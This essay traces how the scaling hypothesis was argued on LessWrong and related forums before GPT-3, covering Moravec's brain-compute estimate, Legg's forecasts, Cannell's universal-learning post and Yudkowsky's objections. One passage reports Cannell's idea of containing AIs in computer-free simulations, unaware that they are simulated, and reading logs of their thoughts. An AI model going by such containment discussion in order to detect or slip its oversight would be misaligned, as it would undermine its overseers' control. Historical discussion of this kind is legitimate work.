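# The scaling hypothesis on LessWrong and related forums before GPT-3: who argued for it, who kept quiet, and what followed

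## What the scaling hypothesis says and where it was argued

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) without major new ideas, given enough parameters, data and computing power. AGI means a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. The claim became widely known after May 2020, when the company OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with ten times as many parameters as any earlier one of its type. Before that, a few people had argued for it on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, and on related blogs and mailing lists. Other readers took the idea seriously but said little, partly because they feared that discussing it would speed up AI development.

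Most AI researchers of the 2010s looked to sources other than scale for progress, mainly new architectures (how the parts of a network connect). Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) says that before the 2020s, the idea that scale alone could suffice was "unfashionable and seen as simplistic". That judgement was made in hindsight, but the essayist Gwern Branwen reported the same disdain in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), while it was still current.

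### Strong and weak forms

The strong form of the scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a learning method that keeps working as networks grow, training ever larger networks on ever more data will produce general intelligence. The weak form is that scale is the main bottleneck, but researchers will also have to make targeted improvements to architectures and algorithms. Someone can believe that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) is important and still reject both forms, because they think AGI requires some insight that no amount of computing power will supply.

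Suppose a laboratory had a thousand times its present budget but no new ideas. Someone who holds the strong form of the hypothesis expects it to get most or all of the way to AGI. Someone who holds the weak form expects it to make large gains, then stall at particular obstacles until fairly ordinary engineering removed them. Someone who thinks only that deep learning is important expects a better product and little else.

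Writers have used the labels "weak" and "strong" inconsistently, so old and new statements are easy to misread. Branwen used "weak scaling hypothesis" for a view he attributed to the London laboratory DeepMind, that researchers must find the right algorithms one by one, as if rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module, although each module can then grow very large. The online textbook chapter *Scaling* credits him with the term but gives it the milder sense used above. The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) define the labels differently in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* Their weak version is only that a model's error falls along a regular curve as computing power grows, and their strong version is that new cognitive abilities appear as the error falls. Someone could accept their weak version without having an opinion on AGI.

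The terms "simple" and "no major new ideas" are also imprecise. The textbook chapter separates general improvements, such as a better training algorithm, from attempts to build human knowledge of a subject into the program, and only the latter go against the spirit of the hypothesis. But general improvements can be hard to find. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that many training algorithms fail at large sizes, and that researchers could scale only once they had a good one (called Adam), careful schedules for the training settings, and the necessary infrastructure. An advocate can call these engineering details, while a sceptic can call them the actual progress. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects how much credit a writer deserves for having said in, say, 2005 that bigger networks would be enough.

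### What a scaling law measures

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns from examples called training data. For a language model, these examples are text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the network predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. Training the usual kind of language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so doubling the number of parameters roughly doubles the compute needed to train on the same text.

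Researchers score the result with a number called the loss, which is low when the model gave high probability to the token that actually came next. A scaling law relates the loss to one of the inputs. For compute it has the form of a power law:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^a

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, C₀ is a constant that sets the scale, and the exponent a determines how fast the loss falls. The law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes.

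The best-known values come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper written mostly at OpenAI. They trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found an exponent of 0.050 for compute spent most efficiently. Their C₀ was 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second. So one petaflop/s-day of training should give a loss of (3.1 × 10⁸)^0.050, or about 2.66, and ten should give about 2.37. Tenfold compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, which is a fall of 11 per cent. The probability the model typically gives the correct next token rises from about 7 per cent to a little over 9.

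These are poor returns. Forethought points out that halving the loss at this exponent takes about a million times more compute. According to Forethought, people still found the result encouraging because spending could grow a great deal. Training runs were so cheap that a large company could pay for one thousands of times bigger than any before it, and the possible benefits were large enough to justify the bill. The straight line also let a laboratory estimate in advance how much a given amount of spending would lower the loss.

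A scaling law estimates a model's loss. The scaling hypothesis also assumes that the trend continues far enough and that a lower loss brings the abilities one cares about. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending but said it eventually must, because nobody can predict language perfectly. They also noticed that two of their equations conflicted at 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so the laws had to fail there or sooner. They left open whether a lower loss would bring those abilities, and suggested that a smooth fall in the loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

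Later evidence supported the suggestion. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports how accurately GPT-3 models of different sizes did three-digit addition. Those with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right, the one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Someone who had known the exact loss curve in January 2020 could not have predicted this from it, so reasonable people could look at the same curve and disagree.

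### From AlexNet to GPT-3

The modern period of deep learning is usually dated from AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered in an image-recognition contest in September 2012. It won easily. With 60 million parameters, it was one of the larger AI models of its day, but Ganguli and colleagues recall that a graduate student trained it for a few thousand dollars on one desktop machine with two graphics processors. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go.

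Two papers published in 2017 mattered more for scaling than they seemed to at the time. In one, researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, an architecture that processes all the tokens of a passage in parallel and so makes good use of large banks of processors. In the other, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, which came out in December, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese company Baidu reported the first large set of measurements of how error falls as training data grow. They trained leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger slices of the same data, using roughly fifty years of processor time. In all four fields the error followed a power law.

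Their more striking finding was that better architectures lowered the whole error curve without changing its slope. If that holds in general, a better architecture gives a one-time gain while more data and computing power keep producing gains, which is close to what the scaling hypothesis requires. But the evidence was limited to a handful of architectures in each field, and error was plotted against data, not compute. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) objected that such measurements showed that a power law existed but couldn't be used to predict how well a given model would do.

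OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The company reported that it had trained the model only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but that the model had picked up some ability to translate, summarise and answer questions. OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a set of equations relating a model's loss to its size, data and compute. They found, as the Baidu group had, that design details mattered little: they could vary the proportions of a network by a factor of 40 and change the loss by only a few per cent. They also concluded that a laboratory with ten times more compute should build a model about five times larger and train it on only twice the data. This advice favoured very large models, until DeepMind overturned it in 2022 and recommended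 increasing model size and data about equally.

In May 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The model had 175 billion parameters and could take on a new task from a few examples in its input, with no further training. According to Branwen's essay, training it took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Four months earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that their scaling laws would break down at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a point they called "many orders of magnitude away".

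### The forums and their readers

The oldest forum for these arguments was SL4, a mailing list that the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky ran from the early 2000s. The name stands for "shock level 4", the top of a scale of how startling people find ideas about future technology. Overcoming Bias, a blog written mainly by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, followed in 2006. LessWrong grew out of it in 2009 and opened the discussion to anyone who registered, with votes on every post and comment. From 2013 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote Slate Star Codex, which reached many people who never visited the forums. The team behind LessWrong launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 for technical work on AI safety. Only approved members could post there, but their posts also appeared on LessWrong. There were also personal sites, including Branwen's and the blogs of the AI safety researcher Paul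 Christiano.

The audience was small but unusually well placed to influence AI research. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that worked on the mathematics of safe AI, and its staff used LessWrong almost as an in-house journal. The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed at Oxford, supported Overcoming Bias in its early years. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker that funded AI safety, published and debated their work on the forums. So did some safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, the two laboratories best able to test whether scaling worked.

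Nobody can now establish how many people at these organisations read the forums without writing for them, but there is published evidence of one connection. Kaplan and colleagues thank Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, among others, for discussions and comments on drafts. Christiano then worked at OpenAI and Cotra at Open Philanthropy, and both wrote for the forums. So at least two people in this circle knew of the scaling results before they were public, although the acknowledgement doesn't show what they concluded.

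### Who counts as an early advocate

The name "scaling hypothesis" became common only in 2020, so searching older archives for the phrase is not much use. One has to look for the idea instead. Thousands of people wrote before 2020 that computers would get faster and that AI would improve, and in hindsight it is easy to mistake such remarks for early statements of the hypothesis.

A stricter test is whether a writer said before GPT-3 that a simple learning method suffices for general intelligence, that compute is the bottleneck, and roughly when there would be enough compute. The first condition excludes the view that Branwen ascribed to DeepMind, that compute matters a great deal but the algorithms still have to be found piece by piece. The second excludes those who believed in a simple master algorithm that nobody had yet discovered and considered faster hardware irrelevant. The third addresses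 Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's objection that believers in emerging abilities never say which ones will appear or when, and so can never turn out to be wrong.

The test is strict enough that the two most important scaling papers fail it. Hestness and colleagues wrote that larger models and data sets would predictably improve accuracy, and Kaplan and colleagues expected larger language models to outperform existing ones, but neither group claimed that scaling would lead to general intelligence, let alone by what year. A writer who meets one or two of the conditions counts as a partial forerunner. Only statements made at the time can settle whether someone meets them. If someone recalled in 2023 that they had believed in scaling all along, that is mainly evidence of what they remember, and weaker evidence of what they believed in 2018.

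## The early case from brain size and computer power, 1998 to 2015

The oldest argument for the scaling hypothesis starts from the human brain. The brain is a network that learns, and it is the only clear example of general intelligence. An estimate of how much computing it does can be combined with the trend in computer prices to predict when machines will match it. At that point, a general learning rule with enough experience should produce general intelligence, much as it does in a child.

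Any part of this argument could be wrong even if the others are right. Most human abilities may be innate, with learning only filling in the details. The estimate of the brain's computing power may be off by a factor of thousands. Computers may stop getting cheaper. Even with a powerful enough machine, someone still has to find the learning rule. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the computer scientist Shane Legg and the LessWrong contributor Jacob Cannell all made versions of the argument between 1998 and 2015. Moravec relied most on hardware, Legg on neuroscience and Cannell on learning.

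### Moravec's estimate from the retina

When Moravec was a student in the early 1970s, the usual view in AI was that computing power was not the obstacle. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought existing computers were good enough and that AI lacked theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly estimated at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec was then trying to make a computer see in stereo, and the machine was far too slow even for that.

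In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) later estimated how much computer power a machine would need. He started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had learned to imitate its job. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10⁹, instructions a second, which is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

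This estimate assumes that brain tissue does about as much computing everywhere as it does in the retina, and that programmers could imitate the rest of the brain as efficiently. Moravec admitted that his figure was too low for simulating real neurons, since it allows each one only 1,000 instructions a second. He meant it for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

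Moravec offered two weak checks on his estimate of the brain's computing power. The chess machine Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent evidence for that fraction. He also noted that ordinary computers have about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, and that the brain fits this ratio if each of its 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, which is also a guess.

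The largest supercomputers of 1998 ran at a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to exceed the brain's computing power within a decade. He did not expect anyone to run AI on them, because nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He thought AI would have to wait until brain-level computing power cost about $1,000. Performance for a given price was doubling roughly every year, which put the date in the 2020s.

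Moravec was about right on the hardware. By the end of 2009, a desktop computer with two good graphics cards could already do about 10¹³ operations a second in the matrix arithmetic that neural networks need, a tenth of his estimate for the brain. But he was wrong about the economics, and the same paper contains the reason. He expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on big central computers, perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the ones in the robots, and then copy the results into every robot. If a company can sell millions of copies of a trained program, an expensive computer to train it may be a good investment. OpenAI did not wait for a $1,000 computer to match the brain before training GPT-3, which would have taken a century on a computer running at 10¹⁴ operations a second.

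Hardware also does nothing without software, which Open Philanthropy calls a basic objection to such forecasts. It notes that Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made similar forecasts, both recognised the objection and offered further arguments. Moravec's main answer was that learning replaces hand-written rules as computers get faster. In the late 1980s, when common machines reached 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything that way. He also inferred that the brain consists largely of regular structures that learning then shapes, because the human genome holds only a few billion bits while the brain has 100 billion neurons.

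AI's slow progress during fifty years of rapidly improving computers looked like evidence against Moravec, but he replied that AI researchers had not had the use of those computers. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while tight budgets kept AI programs at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power available to them doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs for reading, speech recognition and driving began to work. The later history of neural networks fits this account. Dettmers (2015), in a blog post questioning whether computers would match the brain by about 2020, noted that sound ideas from the 1990s were unworkable on slow computers until researchers began to use graphics processors.

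Moravec is therefore a partial forerunner. He named computing power as the bottleneck and gave a date, but he did not claim that one simple learning method would be enough. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) followed the same steps. It estimated the brain's processing power, then when hardware would match it, and then considered ways to create the software. It argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

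### Legg's forecasts

Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2009 he was working among theoretical neuroscientists at University College London. The next year he co-founded DeepMind. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the mean of his distribution, with a 90 per cent chance of a date between 2018 and 2036. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong he put the chance at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, assuming no catastrophe.

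Between 2009 and 2011, the middle of Legg's forecast hardly changed, but the later end became much later. If his 2009 range left equal chances of an earlier and a later date, he was then 95 per cent sure of AGI by 2036. In 2011 he was only 90 per cent sure of it by 2050. Legg later told TIME that he had first made the 2028 forecast more than two decades earlier. His 2009 post gives this some support, because he wrote there that he had been predicting 2025 for the previous ten years.

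Legg's 2009 post does not quite fit his reputation as an early believer in scaling. It treats the algorithm as the bottleneck, so he fails one of the conditions for an early advocate, however short his timelines. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020, two years before it did. He concluded from the trend that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle: "The main question is whether we can find the right algorithms." More power would help researchers search for algorithms and let them use inefficient ones. In the 2011 interview he also allowed that even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from extra computing power, and said that nobody knew.

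Legg hoped to get the algorithms partly from neuroscience. He thought the brain looked like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design", and that researchers were quickly working out its system for reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). The leading experts he had asked expected to understand this system within ten years. He argued that each such finding narrowed the range of designs AGI researchers had to consider. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, was harder to understand, and he doubted that neuroscientists would explain it soon enough to help. He guessed that within ten years, machine learning methods such as deep belief networks (an early kind of many-layered network) would be able to model the world well enough to stand in for the cortex.

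Legg had presented the same picture to an audience of fifty in London that October. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reports that Legg assumed the early 2020s would bring petaflop desktop computers, powerful algorithms similar to deep belief networks, and a fair understanding of reinforcement learning in the brain. Many groups would then build brain-like systems, and those with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster. An almost human-level program might suddenly become superintelligent when it moved to the larger machine. This last step resembles the scaling hypothesis, except that researchers must first find a nearly complete design.

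In the comments on the post, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be so confident when well-informed people, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed neuroscience, AGI and hardware trends had roughly similar estimates, but he conceded that his sample was probably biased.

His guess about the cortex held up better than his reliance on neuroscience. By 2019 machine learning had produced GPT-2, a powerful general model of text, although it used the Transformer, which was not among the methods Legg had listed. GPT-3 did not depend on any discovery about how the brain learns from rewards. Reinforcement learning later became important for refining language models, but laboratories took it from computer science, where it was already well developed in 2009. When asked in 2011 what would show that AGI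 was close, Legg suggested a machine that learned a wide range of games from raw perception and transferred its understanding between them. The path he expected was much closer to DeepMind's programme in the following years than to training a network to predict the next word.

It is too early to judge Legg's date. He still sees a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, by 2028, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. If he is right about the date, it will be only partly for the reasons he gave in 2009.

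### Cannell's universal learning machine

Cannell made the argument on LessWrong itself in June 2015, when neural networks already led in image and speech recognition and DeepMind had trained one to play Atari games. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) contrasted two theories of the mind. According to the evolved modularity hypothesis, which the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made popular, the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs that evolved for tasks such as recognising faces and avoiding predators. Cannell noted that LessWrong's founding essays drew heavily on this view. He defended the universal learning hypothesis, according to which the genes supply only a system for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits, and the brain learns everything else.

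If the first theory is right, AI researchers may have to design a great many mental abilities separately, whereas under the second they need one good learner, a large computer and suitable experience. Cannell defined the learner by its prior (its starting assumptions about which models of the world are likely), an initial utility function that ranks outcomes, and a learning algorithm. The starting program could be short. In theory a small learner is as general as one the size of a planet, but he wrote that in practice differences in quantity "can become effectively qualitative", and later advocates of scaling made much the same argument.

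Cannell's evidence from the cortex came mostly from regions that had taken on unusual jobs. In an experiment published in 2000, neuroscientists rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the region that normally handles sound. That region developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex and could process vision, though not quite as well as the original. A 2011 study found that blind people who find their way by listening to echoes rely mainly on visual cortex to do it. Cannell also made an argument about the genome like Moravec's. Genes can specify every connection in a brain of a thousand neurons, but in a large brain they can only specify how to build modules out of repeating patterns. The main visual area has 200 million neurons, and he saw no reason to think it contained more inborn detail than any other region.

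In the comments, Cannell called the evidence from rewiring and echolocation decisive against evolved modularity, at least for the cortex. It is good evidence that parts of the cortex can adapt to process a different sense, but less direct evidence about reasoning or language. Readers objected, partly because brains have much the same layout from one person to the next, and Cannell conceded that the brain was "certainly not a pure ULM" (universal learning machine).

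Cannell also drew evidence from deep learning. Researchers had taken simple, general algorithms, run them on fast graphics processors and beaten specialised programs at vision, speech and games. Earlier theory had suggested that large networks would get stuck at poor solutions during training, but by 2015 it was clear that this was not the main problem. The results showed that similar learning methods worked on very different kinds of data. Cannell went further and said they proved that simple architectures with universal learning were a path to AGI, "and perhaps the only viable path". That claim was too strong, because researchers still trained a separate network for each task and none of these networks had anything like general intelligence.

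Cannell's case depended less on neuroscience than he implied. Even if evolution hard-wired most of the human mind, a large artificial network might still learn the same skills from data. Proving that the cortex is a universal learner would not identify its learning rule, and Cannell acknowledged that there was little agreement about how the brain does what training algorithms do in artificial networks. The progress of deep learning was better evidence for the scaling hypothesis, and that progress continued after 2015.

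Several of Cannell's predictions held up well. He expected researchers to reach AGI with general learning and only a little built-in knowledge. He also expected the training data to decide what a system became, so that a universal learner would become a visual system if trained on images and a speech recogniser if trained on speech. GPT-2, which picked up some translation and summarising from plain text, was an example. He sided with Robin Hanson, who had argued against Yudkowsky that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to their knowledge and computing resources, and only a little to their architecture. Two years later, the Baidu group found that better architectures did not change the slope of the error curve, which is what one would expect if Hanson and Cannell were right.

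Others did badly, at least as descriptions of the path to GPT-3. Cannell thought successful designs would probably resemble the brain, and he spent much of the post on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. He compared them to a computer's central processor because they seem to route information between regions of the cortex. Google's researchers did not copy the Transformer from any such circuit. He also imagined an AI that learned from experience in a body or a virtual world. For safety, he wanted developers to raise AIs in simulated worlds that had no computer technology and to keep them from knowing that they were in a simulation. That plan would not work for a model trained on internet text, because the text includes writing about computers.

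Cannell wrote that AGI could arrive around the time researchers could train networks with computing power similar to the brain's, measured "very roughly" by neurons and synapses. One graphics processor could already handle 10 million neurons and 10 billion synapses, so he thought a large organisation might soon reach the goal and that AGI could be "surprisingly close". He tied the forecast to a level of hardware and gave no year. Even so, he comes closest of the three writers to meeting all the conditions for an early advocate, because he held that a general learning method was enough and that computing power was what it lacked.

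### A lifetime of computing compared with GPT-3

Moravec and Legg compared brains and computers by speed. To compare a brain with a trained model, one also has to ask how much computing the brain has done by the time it is an adult. It has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Suppose each passes on between 1 and 10 signals a second, and count each signal as one operation. A person aged 32 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is:

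Low estimate: 10¹⁴ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10²³ operations

High estimate: 10¹⁵ × 10 × 10⁹ = 10²⁵ operations

GPT-3's training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3.1 × 10²³ operations, which is three times the low estimate and about a thirtieth of the high one. The table also includes Moravec's figure and two that Cannell gave in the comments on his post. It counts each instruction or signal as one operation.

| Basis of estimate | Operations per second | Total over 10⁹ seconds | Multiple of GPT-3's training |
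|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 0.3 |
| Synapse count, low | 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 0.3 |
| Synapse count, high | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁵ | 32 |
| Cannell, 1,000 graphics processors of 2015 | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 3 |
| Cannell, very efficient future technology | 10¹³ | 10²² | 0.03 |

So OpenAI trained GPT-3 with roughly as much computing as a human brain does in thirty years, on these assumptions. The agreement is loose, since a model trained with a thirtieth of GPT-3's compute, or thirty times as much, would also have fallen within the table's range. It is also unclear whether signals are the right thing to count, because learning may take more computation than passing a signal, or much of the signalling may be redundant. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses the same kind of count to measure communication in the brain, and treats the result as a lower bound on the communication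 a computer would need to simulate the brain at the level of connections and firing. Ajeya Cotra built related estimates into her 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy.

Cannell has since claimed that language models vindicated his post. In a LessWrong comment after GPT-4 came out in 2023, he said that AI systems had begun to match human performance once they reached similar amounts of training compute, and that GPT-4 was at least as capable as the language areas of the human cortex would be in isolation. He granted that it was weak at planning, creativity and controlling a body. His claim has some force, since he had said in public in 2015 that general learning methods would succeed at about this scale. But he changed the measure from neuron and synapse counts in 2015 to training compute in the later comment. If a parameter corresponds to a synapse, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters were less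 than 0.2 per cent of the brain's 100 trillion synapses.

GPT-3 made up the difference by training on more text. At six operations per parameter per token, its training compute implies about 300 billion tokens. A person who heard one word every second for thirty years would hear about a billion words. GPT-3 was much smaller than the brain but was trained on hundreds of times more language than anyone could hear, so the two totals were close. The early argument gave no reason to expect this combination. It depended on the internet, which held more text than any one person could read, and on a training method that could use that text.

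The same amount of computing used for weather forecasts would not have produced intelligence. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) similarly points out in its report on brain computation that even with a computer as powerful as the brain, somebody still has to create a capable and efficient AI system for it, and that training such a system takes far more resources than running it.

Of the three writers, Cannell went furthest in estimating the cost of that work. When a reader asked about the cost of trial and error, he supposed that 100 researchers had tried ten designs a year for 40 years to get from the first neural networks to good image recognition, which makes 40,000 trials. For AGI he allowed a million trials, each lasting ten years of simulated life, which he estimated would take 100 million processor-years and cost about $100 billion. On 2015 processors, that is about 3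 × 10²⁷ operations, or ten thousand times as many as GPT-3's training run. Each trial would have used about 3 × 10²¹ operations, a hundredth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, which was not AGI.

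## How LessWrong readers answered the early case

Readers of these forums argued with the early case in public, and usually gave their reasons. Yudkowsky's best-known objections date from 2008, seven years before Cannell's post, but he had already met the argument in 1998, when Emmanuel Charpentier, a mailing list contributor, suggested copying the brain's network. Artificial networks were still very simple, Charpentier wrote, so one could easily predict that memory, analogy and imagination would emerge in them. *Classical AI vs. connectionism* (Yudkowsky, 1998) replied by defining the two schools of the day. Classical AI researchers wrote programs that manipulate symbols by rules, while connectionists believed that nobody could program intelligence explicitly.

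### Yudkowsky's posts of 2008

In a post of 17 November 2008, Yudkowsky attacked the idea that researchers had to choose between these schools. Promoters of neural networks often reasoned that rule-based programs had failed for decades, so the opposite approach would succeed. He replied that ten thousand failed designs are little evidence of which design will work, and that logic and neural networks were just two of a huge number of methods. Neural networks had also gone thirty years without producing general intelligence. He didn't think that counted against them, but he was tired of hearing people call them revolutionary.

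Yudkowsky had a higher opinion of the mathematics. Backpropagation, the standard training method, works out how much each connection contributed to a network's error and adjusts them all to reduce it. He called it ridiculously simple in hindsight and said it worked well on a wide class of problems. Yet the first network of this kind was built in 1957, and researchers took another seventeen years to find the method. He concluded that theory advances slowly, and that believing AI is thirty years away is no reason to put off work on safe AI. A reader objected that there were now many more researchers with much better computers, so a similar problem would not take seventeen years.

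The next day, in *Failure by Analogy* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that people had high hopes for neural networks because the brain is also parallel and distributed. He gave the example of a circuit board whose beads of solder look a little like abacus beads. The board can add, but not because of the resemblance. Earlier that year, in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, he had challenged builders of neural networks to explain why their networks would be intelligent without comparing them to the brain.

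He was right that resemblance proves little. His objection weakens the simplest version of the early case, that networks will think because brains are networks. It applies less to Moravec's estimate from the retina or Cannell's evidence from deep learning, since neither relied on resemblance alone.

Readers also defended analogy as a source of guesses. One wrote that someone who sees birds flap their wings might sensibly try flapping first when building a flying machine, as long as they don't assume it will work. Under the earlier post, another complained that people can dismiss any comparison with past cases as surface similarity, and that detailed causal reasoning often predicts no better because it invites bias. Both replies are good. The likeness of large networks to the brain was a reason to build some and test whether they would be intelligent, though it could not show that they would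 be.

Yudkowsky's complaint that neural networks are opaque is a different objection, because it would apply even if they worked perfectly. In another 2008 post, he described an enthusiast who found it wonderful that networks solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky saw this as a defect because he hoped for a clean theory of intelligence that would let people make an AI safe. This complaint is almost absent from his post of 17 November, where he even called a neural network "more analyzable" than a logical program, because more of the real work happens on the chip, where he could look at it, and less in the heads of the people typing in the symbols.

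Cannell later proposed raising AIs in simulated worlds and suggested that developers could search logs of the AIs' thoughts. Such logs would be little help to developers who couldn't interpret them, and a reader asked how anyone could tell from a neural network's logs whether it knew it was in a simulation.

Some comments on the 2008 post were about what networks could learn at all. One commenter argued that a network without loops could not tell whether a picture showed one connected object or several, unless it had about as many layers as the picture had points. The same commenter accused researchers in the field of hiding such failures for fear of losing investors. Yudkowsky replied that he was "no fan of neurons" and would not be surprised if nobody had trained a network to do this, since connectedness depends on the whole picture and most networks detect local features.

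Readers also argued briefly about whether algorithms or hardware mattered more. One thought AI needed only the right algorithm, which people could then speed up by adding computing power, just as file sharing had needed only one clever program, Napster or BitTorrent. Another answered that programs for sharing data had existed since the 1970s, and that Napster became famous because it arrived just as connections were getting fast enough. The second reader's view was closer to the scaling hypothesis, though neither reader applied the lesson of file sharing to neural networks.

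### Objections from the brain

By 2015 both sides could argue about working systems, and they knew more neuroscience. A reader called V_V wrote the fullest criticism under Cannell's post. The same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and to a large extent across species. But V_V pointed out that when researchers train an artificial network several times from different random starting points, its units end up doing different jobs each time. If the cortex were one general learner, V_V argued, it ought to vary from person to person in the same way.

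Cannell replied that the brain's wiring could explain the pattern. He argued that the main visual area becomes visual because visual signals arrive there, and that each function has one best place because shorter connections are better. V_V objected that the optic nerves run from the front of the head to the back of the brain, which hardly looks efficient. Cannell answered that the signals first pass through the thalamus, a relay in the centre, so moving the visual area forward wouldn't shorten the connections. If he was right, a learning brain and a brain of inborn modules would both have a consistent layout, so we can't use the layout to determine which we have.

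Cannell had more trouble explaining brain damage. People who lose a particular region may permanently lose the ability to recognise faces or speak normally. If the brain is a general learner, other regions should take over the work, especially since patients are motivated to regain their speech. Cannell said that many people do recover from strokes, but slowly, because they have lost what the damaged tissue had learned as well as the tissue itself. A child takes about ten years to become fully fluent, and he expected an adult with less spare cortex to need at least as long.

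V_V also pointed out that a foal can walk, run and follow its mother within hours of birth, although horses have large brains and long lives. Cannell attributed such skills to the brainstem, which he agreed was mostly inborn circuitry. This limited his claim to the cortex and the other regions that learn.

Another reader pointed out that the rewiring experiments only showed one sensory region taking over the work of another, and asked whether anyone had seen motor cortex learn to process sensory input. Cannell vaguely remembered something similar but could not cite a source. The reader still concluded that the brain was more of a universal learner than they had thought.

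Cannell also defended his theory in a second LessWrong thread that year, where readers tried to put criticisms of AI risk arguments in their strongest form. One critic argued that evolution had given parrots special circuits, because they do better than cats at language tasks although cats have much larger brains. Cannell offered to bet that parrots have more neurons than cats in the equivalent of the cortex. He then cited new research which found that the largest parrots and ravens match many monkey species in the number of these neurons. Even the smallest monkeys have about 400 million neurons in the cortex, while a cat has about 300 million.

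The critic had not known this and conceded that it made sense. But chimpanzees have about six billion such neurons, and the critic thought they did worse than parrots. Cannell replied by pointing to the parrot's long period of learning and the small number of chimpanzees tested. The cat prediction supports his case, although he made the bet and reported the search in the same comment. His answer about chimpanzees is weaker, because he added new factors only after neuron counts had given the wrong result.

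Cannell thought the whole dispute depended on whether the brain's algorithms are complex and whether the brain runs them efficiently. People who think the algorithms are complex and the brain is inefficient have little to learn from the brain, and he put Yudkowsky and MIRI in this group. People who think the algorithms are complex but the brain is efficient should expect engineers to scan and copy brains, which is what Robin Hanson expected. Cannell himself thought the algorithms were simple and the brain ran them close to the physical limits.

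### Objections from machine learning

The critic in the second thread had a background in machine learning and raised objections that bear directly on scale. The critic argued that state-of-the-art networks depended on many hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, and that only a few people could tune them well. Researchers also used different networks for images and sound because one design did not suit both. The critic wrote that nobody believed it was just a question of "throwing yet larger deep learning networks at the problem", and expected progress to come from building knowledge of each task into the architecture.

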